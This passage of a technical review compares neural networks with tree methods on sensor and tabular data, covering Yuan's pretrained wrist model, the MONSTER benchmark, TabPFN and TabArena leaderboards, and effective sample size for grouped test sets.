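The network in Yuan's study was pretrained on unlabelled recordings from 100,000 people, whereas the forest was trained only on the labelled people, at most about a hundred at a time. This difference doesn't matter to a team that wants the best activity labels, because the team should compare every model it could use. The pretrained weights are public, so nobody needs to repeat the pretraining, which took about 420 hours of graphics-processor time.

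The pretrained network differed from the forest in design and also had far more data, so its win can't be credited to the design alone and doesn't establish that networks learn better than trees. The forest also benefited somewhat from people outside the training set, because researchers chose its features using knowledge from decades of work on movement signals.

One of Yuan's experiments reduces the imbalance by pretraining the network on CAPTURE-24 without its labels, using about 150 people instead of 100,000, and fine-tuning it on the other six datasets. The pretrained network beat the same network trained from scratch on all six datasets. It beat the forest on four and lost to it on PAMAP2 and ADL. Pretraining on about 150 unlabelled people therefore provides part of the benefit, but the network beat the forest on every dataset only when pretrained on UK Biobank. Pretraining with CAPTURE-24's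 labels gave a higher score than pretraining without them only on ADL, perhaps because the labels' four broad classes contain little information about how people move.

The forest could also have been stronger. It had only about 20 features, while the forest in *Feature Anchors for Time-Series Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much richer set that included autocorrelation and detailed frequency measurements. This richer forest reached a macro F1 of 92.6% on UCI-HAR and 89.4% on PAMAP2, ahead of many networks trained on the raw signal. The PAMAP2 score isn't comparable with Yuan's 0.753 because the two studies prepared the data differently. But the median lead of 8.5% could well be smaller over a forest with better features.

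A fairer test of the two designs would give the forest the 1,024 features that the pretrained network computes for each window, so that both models benefit from the same unlabelled recordings. If the forest then matched the fully fine-tuned network, the network's advantage would lie in the features it had learned from UK Biobank. If the forest still performed worse, the advantage would more likely come from the network's ability to adjust those features to the labelled task.

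## MONSTER: 29 large datasets that test whether small benchmarks favoured the wrong methods

Activity recognition is a branch of time-series classification, which assigns labels to sequences of measurements of any kind, such as brain signals or the changing colour of a field. For two decades, time-series researchers have ranked methods mainly on two collections of small datasets. Dempster and colleagues argue that these collections favour methods suited to little data and artificially disadvantage neural networks. In February 2025 they released MONSTER, a benchmark of 29 large datasets, but their first results on it only partly support their argument.

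### The UCR and UEA archives

A group at the University of California, Riverside released the UCR archive in 2002 in response to poor experimental practice in the field. By 2018 it had grown from 16 datasets to 128, each with a single channel. In 2018 the University of East Anglia added the UEA archive, 30 datasets with several channels. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) estimate that thousands of publications cite the UCR archive and hundreds cite the UEA archive.

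The median training set has 217 examples in the standard single-channel collection and 255 in the UEA archive, compared with more than 600,000 in CAPTURE-24.

The archives have weaknesses besides their small datasets. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 UCR datasets to their origins and judged that 52 of them pose no real prediction problem. One study, for example, recorded pigs' airway pressure to see whether it could reveal bleeding, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording. In 41 datasets, the test set is not independent of the training set. Larger datasets would not by themselves fix either problem.

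### How leading methods reduce variance

Variance is largest on small training sets, so methods that reduce it do better on a benchmark of small datasets, even if they add some bias. Dempster and colleagues find variance-reducing strategies in almost all the leading methods.

One strategy is ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models. InceptionTime, for example, averages five CNNs that start from different random weights. This cuts the variance due to the starting weights to a fifth. It doesn't reduce the variance due to the choice of training examples, because all five networks learn from the same ones. A random forest also reduces some of that variance, because each tree learns from a different random sample of the examples.

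Another is regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions. A ridge classifier chooses its weights w to minimise:

squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

With a single feature x, a target y and a penalty λ, the solution is w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If λ and Σx² are both 10, the penalty halves the weight and cuts its variance to a quarter. With a thousand times as much data and the same λ, Σx² is about 10,000 and the penalty shrinks the weight by 0.1%. A fixed penalty therefore has less effect as the dataset grows, and does little harm on a large one.

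ROCKET (2020) slides 10,000 random filters along the signal and records each filter's strongest response and the share of its responses that are positive. A ridge classifier then learns from these numbers. Because training never changes the filters, they can't fit the quirks of a small training set or adapt to a large one. Dempster and colleagues add that such methods may benefit from double descent, in which test error falls again once a model has far more adjustable weights than training examples.

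### Random against learned filters on satellite data

Dempster and colleagues illustrated the argument with two small CNNs whose learning curves cross. The data cover farmland in one part of France, where a satellite measured ten bands of light on 24 dates in 2017. Each pixel is one example, and the task is to assign it to one of 17 classes of crop or other land cover.

The first network has one layer of 100 fixed random filters and learns little more than the 1,700 weights that connect them to the 17 classes. The second has two layers of 100 filters each and learns all of them. Its second layer alone has 10,000 weights for each time step that a filter covers. The first network had the lower error on small training sets but the higher error on larger ones.

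The argument predicts this pattern, but the set-up probably exaggerates it. Both networks trained for 500 passes through the data at every size, with no explicit regularisation. With few examples, people would normally add regularisation or stop training early, which would help the learned filters most and move the crossover to a smaller training set. The networks also differ in both depth and whether they learn their filters, so the curves can't separate the two effects.

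### The baseline test

The MONSTER datasets contain between 10,299 and 59,268,823 series each. Seven contain audio, seven satellite data, seven activity recognition data and four brain recordings (EEG). The others cover pedestrian counts, road traffic, earthquakes and distracted drivers. Dempster and colleagues divided each dataset into five fixed parts and tested on each part in turn. They split activity recognition datasets by person if the data came from more than one person.

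MONSTER compared four networks with three other methods. FCN and TempCNN are plain CNNs with three convolutional layers. H-InceptionTime is an ensemble of five larger CNNs that also contain some hand-designed filters. ConvTran combines convolutional layers with attention, which lets each part of the signal draw on every other part. One of the other three methods, Hydra, arranges random filters in groups, counts how often each filter is the best match in its group, and passes the counts to a ridge classifier.

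The other two methods use extremely randomised trees, which resemble a random forest but choose split thresholds partly at random. One uses the raw readings and serves as a naive baseline. The other, Quant, first converts the readings to quantiles.

Maniar (2025) explains in *The Meta-Learning Gap* how Quant computes its quantiles. Quant takes the whole series, then its halves, quarters and so on down to 32 pieces. From a piece with m readings, it takes 1 + ⌊(m − 1)/4⌋ evenly spaced quantiles, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A window of 128 readings gives 32 quantiles as a whole, 16 for each half and 8 for each quarter. Each of the six levels of division gives 32 quantiles, so the total is 192. Quant subtracts the piece's mean from every second quantile, so that those quantiles describe the signal's shape regardless of its average value. Quant repeats these steps for the changes between readings,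 the changes in those changes, and the strength of each frequency.

The forest on CAPTURE-24 also used quantiles, but only of the entire window. Quant's shorter pieces preserve some information about when something happened.

| Method | Mean error | Datasets won and lost against Quant | Training time for all 29 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quant | 0.188 | – | 20 hours (processor) |
| ConvTran | 0.195 | 16–13 | 5 days 6 hours (graphics card) |
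| H-InceptionTime | 0.197 | 17–12 | 6 days 6 hours (graphics card) |
| Hydra | 0.227 | 8–21 | 48 minutes (graphics card) |
| TempCNN | 0.253 | 10–19 | 2 days 9 hours (graphics card) |
| Randomised trees on raw readings | 0.274 | 3–26 | 5 hours (processor) |
| FCN | 0.288 | 6–23 | 2 days 12 hours (graphics card) |

The times are for one round of training per dataset, so the full five-part test took about five times as long. The processor times aren't directly comparable with the others, but Quant took less than a day on four processor cores, while H-InceptionTime took almost a week on a powerful graphics card.

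Deep learning was not clearly ahead on the large datasets. The top three methods, Quant, ConvTran and H-InceptionTime, did not differ significantly (p = 0.72 for Quant against ConvTran, 0.83 for Quant against H-InceptionTime and 0.58 for ConvTran against H-InceptionTime). The other two networks did significantly worse than Quant, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice between networks and trees.

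Hydra's results do fit the original argument. It uses random filters and a regularised linear classifier, and it lost to ConvTran on 23 datasets and to H-InceptionTime on 24. Both differences were significant. Quant doesn't have the same fixed limit, because its trees can keep growing as data accumulates. The typical tree had 275 leaves (end points) on one of the EEG datasets and 379,112 on the road-traffic dataset, which has 1.5 million series. A tree method can therefore reduce its bias on large data, so bias-variance theory doesn't simply favour trees for small data and networks for large data.

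Favouritism is an unlikely explanation for the result. Members of the team had helped to design Quant and Hydra, but also ConvTran and TempCNN.

### Why mean error and wins name different leaders

Quant has the lowest mean error, but each of the two best networks wins on more datasets than it loses against Quant. The two measures can disagree because one very poor result can outweigh many small wins in the mean, while a win count ignores the size of each difference. For example, ConvTran's error on WISDM2 is 0.258 against Quant's 0.263, which counts as much as any other win.

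Saadatmand, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification*, publish errors for each dataset, and their averages for Quant and ConvTran match the original ones. One dataset, LenDB, accounts for Quant's lead. The task is to tell earthquakes from background noise, and ConvTran's error is 0.488, while Quant's is about 0.056. Without LenDB, the order reverses:

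| | Quant | ConvTran |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, 29 datasets | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| Mean error, 28 datasets without LenDB | 0.193 | 0.185 |

An error of 0.488 with two classes suggests that ConvTran learned almost nothing. Several other networks had errors of around 0.06 or lower, so networks can learn the task. ConvTran may have failed because of the scale of the readings, which are so small that Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Big Models, Small Gains*, multiplied them by a million for their own experiments. If so, a simple fix to the data preparation would change which method has the lowest mean error on MONSTER. A user who can't check for such failures would still have good reason to prefer the method that avoids them.

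The win counts are weak evidence too. A fair coin tossed 29 times comes up heads at least 16 times in 36% of cases, and at least 17 times in 23%. The 29 datasets are also not independent. Four are versions of the same French satellite data, two use the same recordings of spoken digits, and two use the same EEG recordings with different labels. Swelam and colleagues object to similar double counting in the UCR archive, where several channels of one recording count as separate datasets. Middlehurst and colleagues report that TimeSen2Crop, another satellite dataset, has since been removed from the benchmark because of problems with its labels.

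The four French datasets show how hard it can be to interpret a win. Two contain all the land parcels, and two contain a random 10% of them. With 17 classes, the errors are:

| | Quant | ConvTran |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of parcels | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| All parcels | 0.054 | 0.037 |

The apparent crossover between trees and networks at several million examples may not be an effect of size alone, because the networks' poor results on the smaller version look more like failed training than high variance. Eight of the networks that Saadatmand and colleagues tested have errors between 0.40 and 0.41 on that version, and the same eight have almost identical errors when there are more classes to distinguish. They may have given nearly every pixel the most common label. Quant's error also falls by a factor of five with ten times the data, which is unusually steep, so the two versions may differ in something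 besides size.

### Did the set-up hold the networks back?

Training stopped after about 24 hours in each of the five rounds, or after one pass through the data if that took longer. This limit can't have affected many datasets. ConvTran's total was 126 hours, enough for at most five datasets at 24 hours each, and H-InceptionTime's was 150 hours, enough for at most six. The full French datasets, with 47 million training series each, are the most likely to have reached the limit. ConvTran already beat Quant on those, though more time might have lowered its error further.

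The networks were also small. ConvTran had between 27,000 and 487,000 weights, depending on the dataset, and H-InceptionTime had 0.9 to 1.4 million, against 10 million for Yuan's pretrained network. Saadatmand and colleagues enlarged a different small network, but its mean error barely changed, going from 0.191 to 0.190 with a second layer and to 0.192 with double the width. Those networks still had fewer than 100,000 weights, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a network a hundred times larger could perform with tens of millions of examples.

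The rule for when to stop training may also have handicapped the networks. Dempster and colleagues applied it by checking performance on a random 10% of the training examples. In activity recognition, those examples come from people already in the training set, so they are a poor guide to performance on new people. Quant has no stopping rule. Checking performance on all the data from a few held-out people instead would show whether this made a difference.

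None of the networks was pretrained, although pretraining had helped so much on wrist recordings. Jain and colleagues tested this on six MONSTER datasets with two networks pretrained to forecast time series: Reverso, with 2.6 million weights, and Chronos-Bolt, with 205 million. They froze the networks, trained a ridge classifier on their features and varied the share of labels. The competitors were Quant, Hydra and two descendants of ROCKET. The best pretrained version was reliably worse than the best competitor in 15 of 17 settings and tied in the other two. Both activity datasets in the test come from phones:

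| Dataset | Labels used | Best accuracy without pretraining | Best accuracy with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCIActivity | 1% | 92.2% | 75.3% |
| UCIActivity | 10% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| UCIActivity | 100% | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| WISDM2 | 1% | 75.3% | 70.6% |
| WISDM2 | 10% | 76.5% | 72.4% |
| WISDM2 | 100% | 75.8% | 73.4% |

The pretrained networks trailed most when labels were scarcest, which is where pretraining should help most. On UCIActivity with 1% of the labels, Chronos-Bolt's pretrained features did give 23 points more accuracy than those of an identical network with random weights, but they still fell well short of features designed for classification.

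This doesn't contradict the UK Biobank results, because the two networks were trained on different data. Reverso's training data came mainly from areas such as energy, traffic, weather and sales, with no activity dataset listed by name. Both networks also rescale each channel before processing it, which removes its level and range. This hides the phone's tilt, which helps to distinguish lying from standing. When Jain and colleagues also gave the classifier simple statistics about level and range, its accuracy on UCIActivity rose by 6 to 9 points. No one has yet compared a network pretrained on movement data with Quant on these datasets.

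Six of the seven activity datasets also have many windows from few people, a limit that no change to the networks would remove. Skoda has 14,117 windows of one car mechanic's gestures, and five others each come from between 4 and 36 people. Only WISDM2, which volunteers recorded in daily life, draws on a larger group. Quant has the lowest mean error across the seven datasets at 0.167, followed by ConvTran at 0.172, but this is weak evidence of which would do better with recordings from thousands of people. The gap of 0.005 is also much smaller than the variation between test groups. On USCActivity, which has 14 people, Quant's error has a standard deviation of 0.085 across the five groups.

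### Later results on MONSTER

In May 2026, Saadatmand and colleagues reported a slightly lower mean error than Quant's, 0.187 against 0.188, with a state-space model called MS4N. Such a model keeps a running summary h of the signal and updates it with each new reading x:

new h = a × old h + b × x

The model learns a and b, and computes many such summaries in parallel. If a is 0.9, a reading from ten steps ago still has 35% of its original influence, so with a suitable a the model can retain information for as long as the task requires. MS4N has only about 25,000 weights.

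MS4N's lead over Quant comes entirely from the seven audio datasets, some of which have almost 48,000 readings per example. Its mean error on these is 0.101, compared with 0.159 for Quant. On the other 22 datasets, Quant has the lower mean error, at 0.197 compared with 0.215 for MS4N. On activity recognition alone, Quant's mean error is 0.167 and MS4N's is 0.187.

Average rank gives yet another leader. Saadatmand and colleagues ranked all their models on each dataset and averaged the ranks, for both MONSTER and the small UEA datasets. (The MONSTER figure for MS4N follows from the ranks they give for each type of data.)

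| | ConvTran | MS4N | Quant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank on MONSTER, among 15 models | 4.28 | 5.00 | 5.34 |
| Average rank on UEA, among 13 models | 3.83 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The two networks rank above Quant on both the small UEA datasets and the large MONSTER ones. If small datasets had been hiding the networks' strength, Quant should have ranked above them on UEA and fallen behind on MONSTER.

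However, some of the methods that small benchmarks supposedly favoured most have not been tested on the large datasets. HIVE-COTE 2.0, an ensemble of four kinds of non-neural classifier, is among the most accurate methods on the small archives. Maniar reports that it took 340 hours to train on 112 UCR datasets, while ROCKET took under three hours, so HIVE-COTE 2.0 is impractical for millions of series. Middlehurst and colleagues compared published results for HIVE-COTE 2.0, ConvTran and four other methods on 25 UEA datasets. ConvTran had the best average rank and HIVE-COTE 2.0 won on the most datasets, but the difference between them was not significant.

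Maniar tested an ensemble that needs less computation, combining Hydra and Quant, on ten MONSTER datasets with between 7,898 and 1.2 million training examples. The best of six ways of combining them raised mean accuracy from 0.829 to 0.836, with gains on seven of the ten datasets. Ensembling can therefore still improve accuracy on large datasets, though the gain is about as small as the gaps between MONSTER's leading methods.

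## Data in tables: neural networks against boosted trees

Computing 40 features for every ten-second window gives researchers a table with one row per window and one column per feature. Banks and hospitals keep tables of the same form, with a row for each customer or patient. Researchers have compared neural networks with boosted trees on such tables more than on any other kind of data, and the results show that a larger training set doesn't always favour the more flexible model.

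### Learning curves that cross in both directions

*Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) is an early large comparison of two simpler kinds of model, decision trees and logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. This is the 36-dataset comparison that Viering and Loog describe. Perlich and colleagues trained both kinds of model on random samples of increasing size and averaged the results over ten repeats. The largest training set had between 320 and 1.2 million examples, depending on the dataset.

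| Result as the training set grew | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Trees better at every size | 9 |
| Logistic regression better at every size | 5 |
| Trees overtook logistic regression | 11 |
| Logistic regression overtook trees | 4 |
| No clear difference at the largest size | 6 |
| Different results for accuracy and for ranking | 1 |

In 11 of the 15 cases where the learning curves crossed, logistic regression did better with few examples and trees did better with many, which matches the usual summary. In the other four, logistic regression, the simpler model, overtook trees as the training set grew.

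How well the classes can be separated explains much of this. Perlich and colleagues measured separability by the highest area under the ROC curve (AUC) that any method reached. They excluded three datasets that every method solved. Of the 20 others with an AUC of 0.85 or more, trees were more accurate on 18 at the largest training size. Of the 13 with an AUC of 0.8 or less, logistic regression was better on six, trees were better on two, and five had no clear winner. This noisier group includes three of the four datasets on which logistic regression started behind trees but finished ahead. Perlich and colleagues suggest that when the signal is weak, a tree fits noise because it searches through so many possible splits.

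The stopping point can decide the winner. On a dataset of patents, trees overtook logistic regression only after 100,000 examples. The researchers also worked out how far someone could sway the overall tally just by choosing the training size for each dataset:

| Training sizes chosen to favour | Trees more accurate | No clear difference | Logistic regression more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 22 | 13 | 1 |
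| Logistic regression | 8 | 14 | 14 |

An earlier study by Lim, Loh and Shih found that logistic regression made 7% fewer errors than the same tree program over 32 datasets. Their training sets averaged 900 examples, whereas half of those in the 2003 study grew to 12,800 or more. Perlich and colleagues think this difference explains at least part of the disagreement. They also warn against the common shortcut of picking the best method on a small sample and then training only that method on all the data.

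### Why trees did well against networks

By the late 2010s, the main comparison was between boosted trees and deep networks, and many people expected large datasets to settle which was better. In *Deep learning in business analytics and operations research*, Kraus, Feuerriegel and Oztekin (2018) reproduce a sketch, which they credit to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, of deep networks improving as data grows while other methods level off. The sketch is not based on measurements. In the 2003 experiments, logistic regression did level off, but the trees were almost always still improving at the largest training-set size.

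Later studies did not show networks overtaking trees on tabular data. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) asked in the title of their paper why tree-based models still outperform deep learning on such data. In *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024) count that paper among several independent studies which found that new networks often did worse than their inventors had reported. A larger study by McElfresh and colleagues (2023) found that trees and networks performed about equally well on many datasets, though trees handled irregular features, such as those with a few extreme values, better than some networks did.

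Researchers often explain the trees' strength by two properties of tables. First, many columns are uninformative. A tree ignores a column by never splitting on it, but the first layer of an ordinary network mixes all the columns, so the network has to learn from the data which ones to give almost no weight. Second, the right answer can change abruptly, as when a loan becomes available at a certain income. A tree captures a jump with one split, whereas a network trained in small steps tends to learn smooth functions first and needs more examples to fit a sharp edge. Both problems should shrink as the dataset grows, which would favour networks on large tables, but other properties of the data can matter more than its size, as with the noisy datasets in the 2003 study.

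### Predicting from the training table without fitting weights

TabPFN is a neural network pretrained to make predictions on new tables, so it needs no training on the user's data. Hollmann and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and described a second version in *Nature* in January 2025, in a paper on accurate predictions from small datasets.

The pretraining tables are synthetic. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe how they generated them for a later model of the same kind:

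1. The software picks the number of rows, columns and classes at random.
2. It draws a random network of causes and effects and passes numbers through it. Each point computes a random function of the points that feed into it.
3. It turns some points into visible columns and one into the label. It throws away tables whose label can't be predicted from the columns.

The model receives some rows of each table with their labels and predicts the labels of the others. It trains on about 35 million tables, in 550,000 steps of 64 tables each. After that, its weights stay fixed.

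To classify new rows, a user gives the model the whole labelled table together with the unlabelled rows. For each unlabelled row, the model assigns a similarity score s to every training row and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of row i = exp(sᵢ) / sum of exp(s) over all training rows

In simplified form, the predicted probability of a class is the total weight of the training rows with that label. For example, if three training rows labelled walking, sitting and walking have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model predicts walking with a probability of 0.76. This resembles k-nearest neighbours, except that the model has learned from millions of tables which similarities matter, and it uses the whole training table to assess them.

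Little has to be estimated from the user's own data, which is why the method suits small tables. As with pretraining on sensor recordings, the network's experience comes from elsewhere. The early versions could handle only small tables, because comparing every row with every other takes a great deal of computing. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from the company that now develops the model, gives these limits:

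| Version | Year | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

CAPTURE-24 has 618,129 training windows, more than any version of TabPFN before TabPFN-3 could handle. Even with TabPFN-3, doubling the rows of a table that size roughly quadruples the computing time.

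The newest models also convert each number into sines and cosines at several learned frequencies, which helps them handle abrupt changes. At a frequency of 25, the values 0.50 and 0.51 become the pairs (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so the next layer can easily respond to a difference of 0.01.

### Who leads, at which size and after how much tuning

The main public comparison is TabArena, a leaderboard that accepts new models as they appear. In *TabArena*, the paper that launched it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 datasets and ran 16 models about 25 million times in total. They found that the best networks, including those pretrained for small data, matched or beat boosted trees.

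TabArena tests many models with default settings, after tuning, and as ensembles of several tuned versions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence needed for claims of record performance, reports that ensembling is essential for showing a model's full potential.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

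The table shows part of the results that Prior Labs published in September 2026. The rating scale sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000. A model rated 100 points above another beats it 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above beats it 91% of the time. RealMLP is a plain network trained from scratch on each dataset, and CatBoost is another implementation of boosted trees. The last column gives the typical training time over all 51 datasets, including any tuning.

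| Model | Elo, 500 to 10,000 training rows (36 datasets) | Elo, 10,000 to 100,000 (15 datasets) | Training seconds per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, default | 1,796 | 2,293 | 2 |
| RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 1,455 | 1,608 | 2,951 |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1,372 | 1,572 | 417 |
| CatBoost, tuned ensemble | 1,349 | 1,600 | 1,346 |
| XGBoost, tuned ensemble | 1,311 | 1,534 | 693 |
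| CatBoost, default | 1,305 | 1,572 | 6 |
| RealMLP, default | 1,212 | 1,264 | 10 |
| LightGBM, default | 1,158 | 1,260 | 2 |

TabPFN-3.5 performs far better than boosted trees in both size groups without any tuning. Its two-second time excludes pretraining, which its maker has already done.

Among the models trained from scratch, the winner depends on the tuning budget. With default settings, CatBoost beats RealMLP in both groups. Tuning and ensembling help RealMLP much more than CatBoost, and put it 106 points ahead on the smaller datasets. On the larger ones the two are nearly tied, at 1,608 and 1,600. So the network does relatively worse on the larger datasets with or without tuning and ensembling, the opposite of what Ng's sketch would suggest. However, the two groups contain different datasets, and the ratings in the larger-data group are uncertain by almost 100 points in either direction.

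By October the top of the leaderboard had changed. The snapshot that Cheng and colleagues published has 99 entries, many of them versions of the same model:

| Place | Model | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kumo-Tabular, default | 1,957 |
| 2 | LimiX-2, default | 1,948 |
| 4 | TabPFN-3.5, default | 1,859 |
| 21 | RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 1,476 |
| 25 | LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1,411 |
| 36 | XGBoost, tuned ensemble | 1,359 |

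The order of the first few entries is uncertain because their error ranges overlap widely. The highest-ranked boosted-tree entry is the LightGBM ensemble, in 25th place.

Like the win counts on MONSTER, Elo does not measure the size of each win. TabArena also reports improvability, the share of a model's error that switching to the best model for each dataset would remove. In the September results, Google's TabFM is 86 Elo points behind TabPFN-3.5 but has the better (lower) improvability, 6.1% against 7.0%. Prior Labs attributes this mainly to two datasets that are solved almost perfectly, where a tiny absolute difference in error is a large relative difference.

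*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets with between 100 and a million training rows. Pretrained table models led or matched their rivals on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. On the 22 larger datasets, however, the pretrained models TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 fell far behind tuned trees and tuned networks. Tuning covered only 25 random settings per model, so more tuning might have widened the gap.

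Pretrained networks for tables reverse the usual pattern by beating other models on small datasets and losing to them on large ones. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap, but Prior Labs report that tuned ensembles of plain networks still do best on the large tables.

### How the choice of datasets affects the ranking

Kohli and colleagues gathered 187 classification datasets from papers and collections on deep learning for tables. Half of the datasets were more than 20 years old. About 70% of the sources used ten or fewer datasets in their main experiments. The two most popular datasets, Covertype and Adult, were among the 36 in the 2003 study. Kohli and colleagues list Adult among the datasets that researchers should no longer use.

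One study tuned 11 models on 187 datasets, trying 100 settings for each, and then checked how the ranking depended on which datasets were included. Small random selections gave contradictory rankings. The study also sorted the datasets by age and ranked the models on ten at a time. CatBoost did well in most periods, but a neural network called FT-Transformer ranked first on datasets from around 2014, and four different tree methods ranked first at various points between 1998 and 2012. A researcher could therefore honestly support either neural networks or boosted trees with results from ten real datasets.

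The newer benchmarks therefore select datasets more strictly. TabArena kept 51 of 1,053 candidates and BeyondArena kept 142 of 1,128, mostly rejecting duplicates, datasets that don't represent a real application and datasets never meant for prediction. Selection still takes judgement, and only one person made the decision for about half the BeyondArena datasets.

The people who run these benchmarks also build some of the models they test. The team behind BeyondArena includes developers of TabPFN, TabICLv2 and RealMLP, and some of TabArena's maintainers work at Prior Labs. They disclose these ties, which are unlikely to explain the poor results of pretrained models on large tables, because those results count against their own products. Models from other companies have also overtaken TabPFN-3.5 on TabArena.

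### What carries over to sensor features

Purucker and colleagues tested which dataset properties were associated with a poor rank for the best pretrained model. Only two were statistically significant: more than 100,000 training rows, and a grouped split, in which no group appears in both the training and the test set. A subject-wise split is a grouped split in which each person is a group. CAPTURE-24 has both properties, so the high ratings of pretrained models on TabArena are weak evidence of how they would perform on it. A dataset like PAMAP2, with about 2,900 windows, is small enough to suit these models but still needs a grouped split.

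Pretrained table models may be at a disadvantage on grouped data. Tuning can check a model's settings on groups left out of training, which favours settings that work for new groups. A pretrained model instead takes in all the training rows at once, and BeyondArena normally removes the column that identifies the group. When Prior Labs restored that column on datasets where labels vary within a group, TabPFN-3.5 rose from sixth place to first on grouped data with up to 100,000 rows. Including the group column might also help with sensor features, since a model given each person's identity could avoid treating windows from the same person as independent examples.

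The wrong kind of split can also change the ranking. Purucker and colleagues split the rows of two grouped datasets at random and compared the resulting rankings of models with the correct ones. Kendall's τ was 0.49 and 0.60, so between a fifth and a quarter of the pairs of models swapped places.

Activity-recognition studies usually compare networks with a random forest, which is a weak baseline on tabular data. On the TabArena benchmark, a tuned LightGBM ensemble would be expected to beat a default random forest in about 91% of comparisons. A network that beats a forest on sensor features therefore might not beat the best model for tabular data. However, boosted trees don't always beat forests on sensor data. A tuned XGBoost had a lower macro F1 than the random forest when classifying intensity levels in CAPTURE-24.

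Neither leaderboard can establish whether neural networks or boosted trees work better on sensor data. TabArena's results come from ordinary tables, and Purucker and colleagues deliberately left time-series classification for later work. Kohli and colleagues argue that features extracted from images or video should no longer count as tabular data, because networks that work on the raw images do so much better. This argument is weaker for sensor data, where the advantage of using the raw signal has been far smaller and less consistent, but any model given a table can still use only the information that the features retain.

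Two short signals show how much this limit can cost:

- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1
- 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1

Two windows of sensor data could have the same minimum, maximum, mean and median even if one records a regular shake and the other a single change of posture. A table with only those four columns would contain the same row twice, so any model would have to give both windows the same label. If 10% of all windows belonged to such pairs with different labels, any classifier would get at least 5% of all predictions wrong, however many people took part.

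CAPTURE-24's 40 features include frequencies and peaks, which would separate these two signals, but they can't preserve every difference among windows of 3,000 readings. The choice of features can therefore matter more than the choice of model, as the SVM's much lower score on HARTH with a minimal feature set suggests. Replacing a forest with the latest pretrained table model would make better use of a team's existing features. But if the missing information is in the order or shape of the movements, the team needs new features, such as Quant's separate quantiles for each part of the window, or a model that works on the raw signal.

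## Why thousands of windows from a few people are not thousands of tests

Chan and colleagues tested their models on 304,070 windows, but those windows came from 51 people. A model that misclassifies the way one person stands may repeat the error in hundreds of windows. Many of the gaps between models on sensor data are only 0.01 or 0.02, so it matters whether researchers count windows or people when they estimate uncertainty.

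### Standard errors and effective sample size

A test score is an estimate, because a different sample of test data would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over many such samples. In large samples, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true value about 95% of the time. For a model with accuracy p on n independent windows:

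standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Acquah and colleagues tested a smoothed forest that was right 87.2% of the time. With 304,070 independent windows, that accuracy would have a standard error of 0.06 percentage points, or a margin of about ±0.1 points.

The formula assumes that a mistake on one window makes a mistake on any other window no more likely. Two windows from the same person break this assumption. Let ρ be the correlation between them, where each window counts as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A person with m windows contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances to the total, so the variance of that person's accuracy is:

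(p(1 − p)/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the inflation due to dependence. Dividing the number of windows by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent windows that would have the same standard error:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies effective sample sizes to classifiers tested on grouped data.

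CAPTURE-24's test set has about 5,962 windows per person, so even a small ρ has a large effect:

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Margin for an accuracy of 87.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 304,070 | ±0.001 |
| 0.01 | 5,017 | ±0.009 |
| 0.05 | 1,017 | ±0.021 |
| 0.10 | 509 | ±0.029 |

A realistic value of ρ is about 0.05. Acquah and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.080 in the forest's accuracy across people, which is a variance of 0.0064. The variance for a single window is 0.872 × 0.128, or 0.112. The ratio of these variances, 0.057, is roughly ρ when each person has thousands of windows. The study used 30-second windows, so ρ could differ somewhat for ten-second windows.

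With many windows per person, the effective sample size approaches the number of people divided by ρ, here 51/0.05 = 1,020. Recording the same people for a week would therefore add almost nothing to the current effective sample size of 1,017, while testing on twice as many people would double it. The formula slightly understates the benefit of longer recordings because it treats all of a person's windows as equally alike, and windows from different days are probably less alike than windows from the same afternoon.

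### The intervals published with CAPTURE-24

Chan and colleagues gave a 95% interval for every score, usually about 0.002 on either side. They calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, and computes the score again. The spread of the scores over their 100 draws shows how uncertain the original score is. They did not specify whether they drew windows or people, and their journal version has the same intervals and description.

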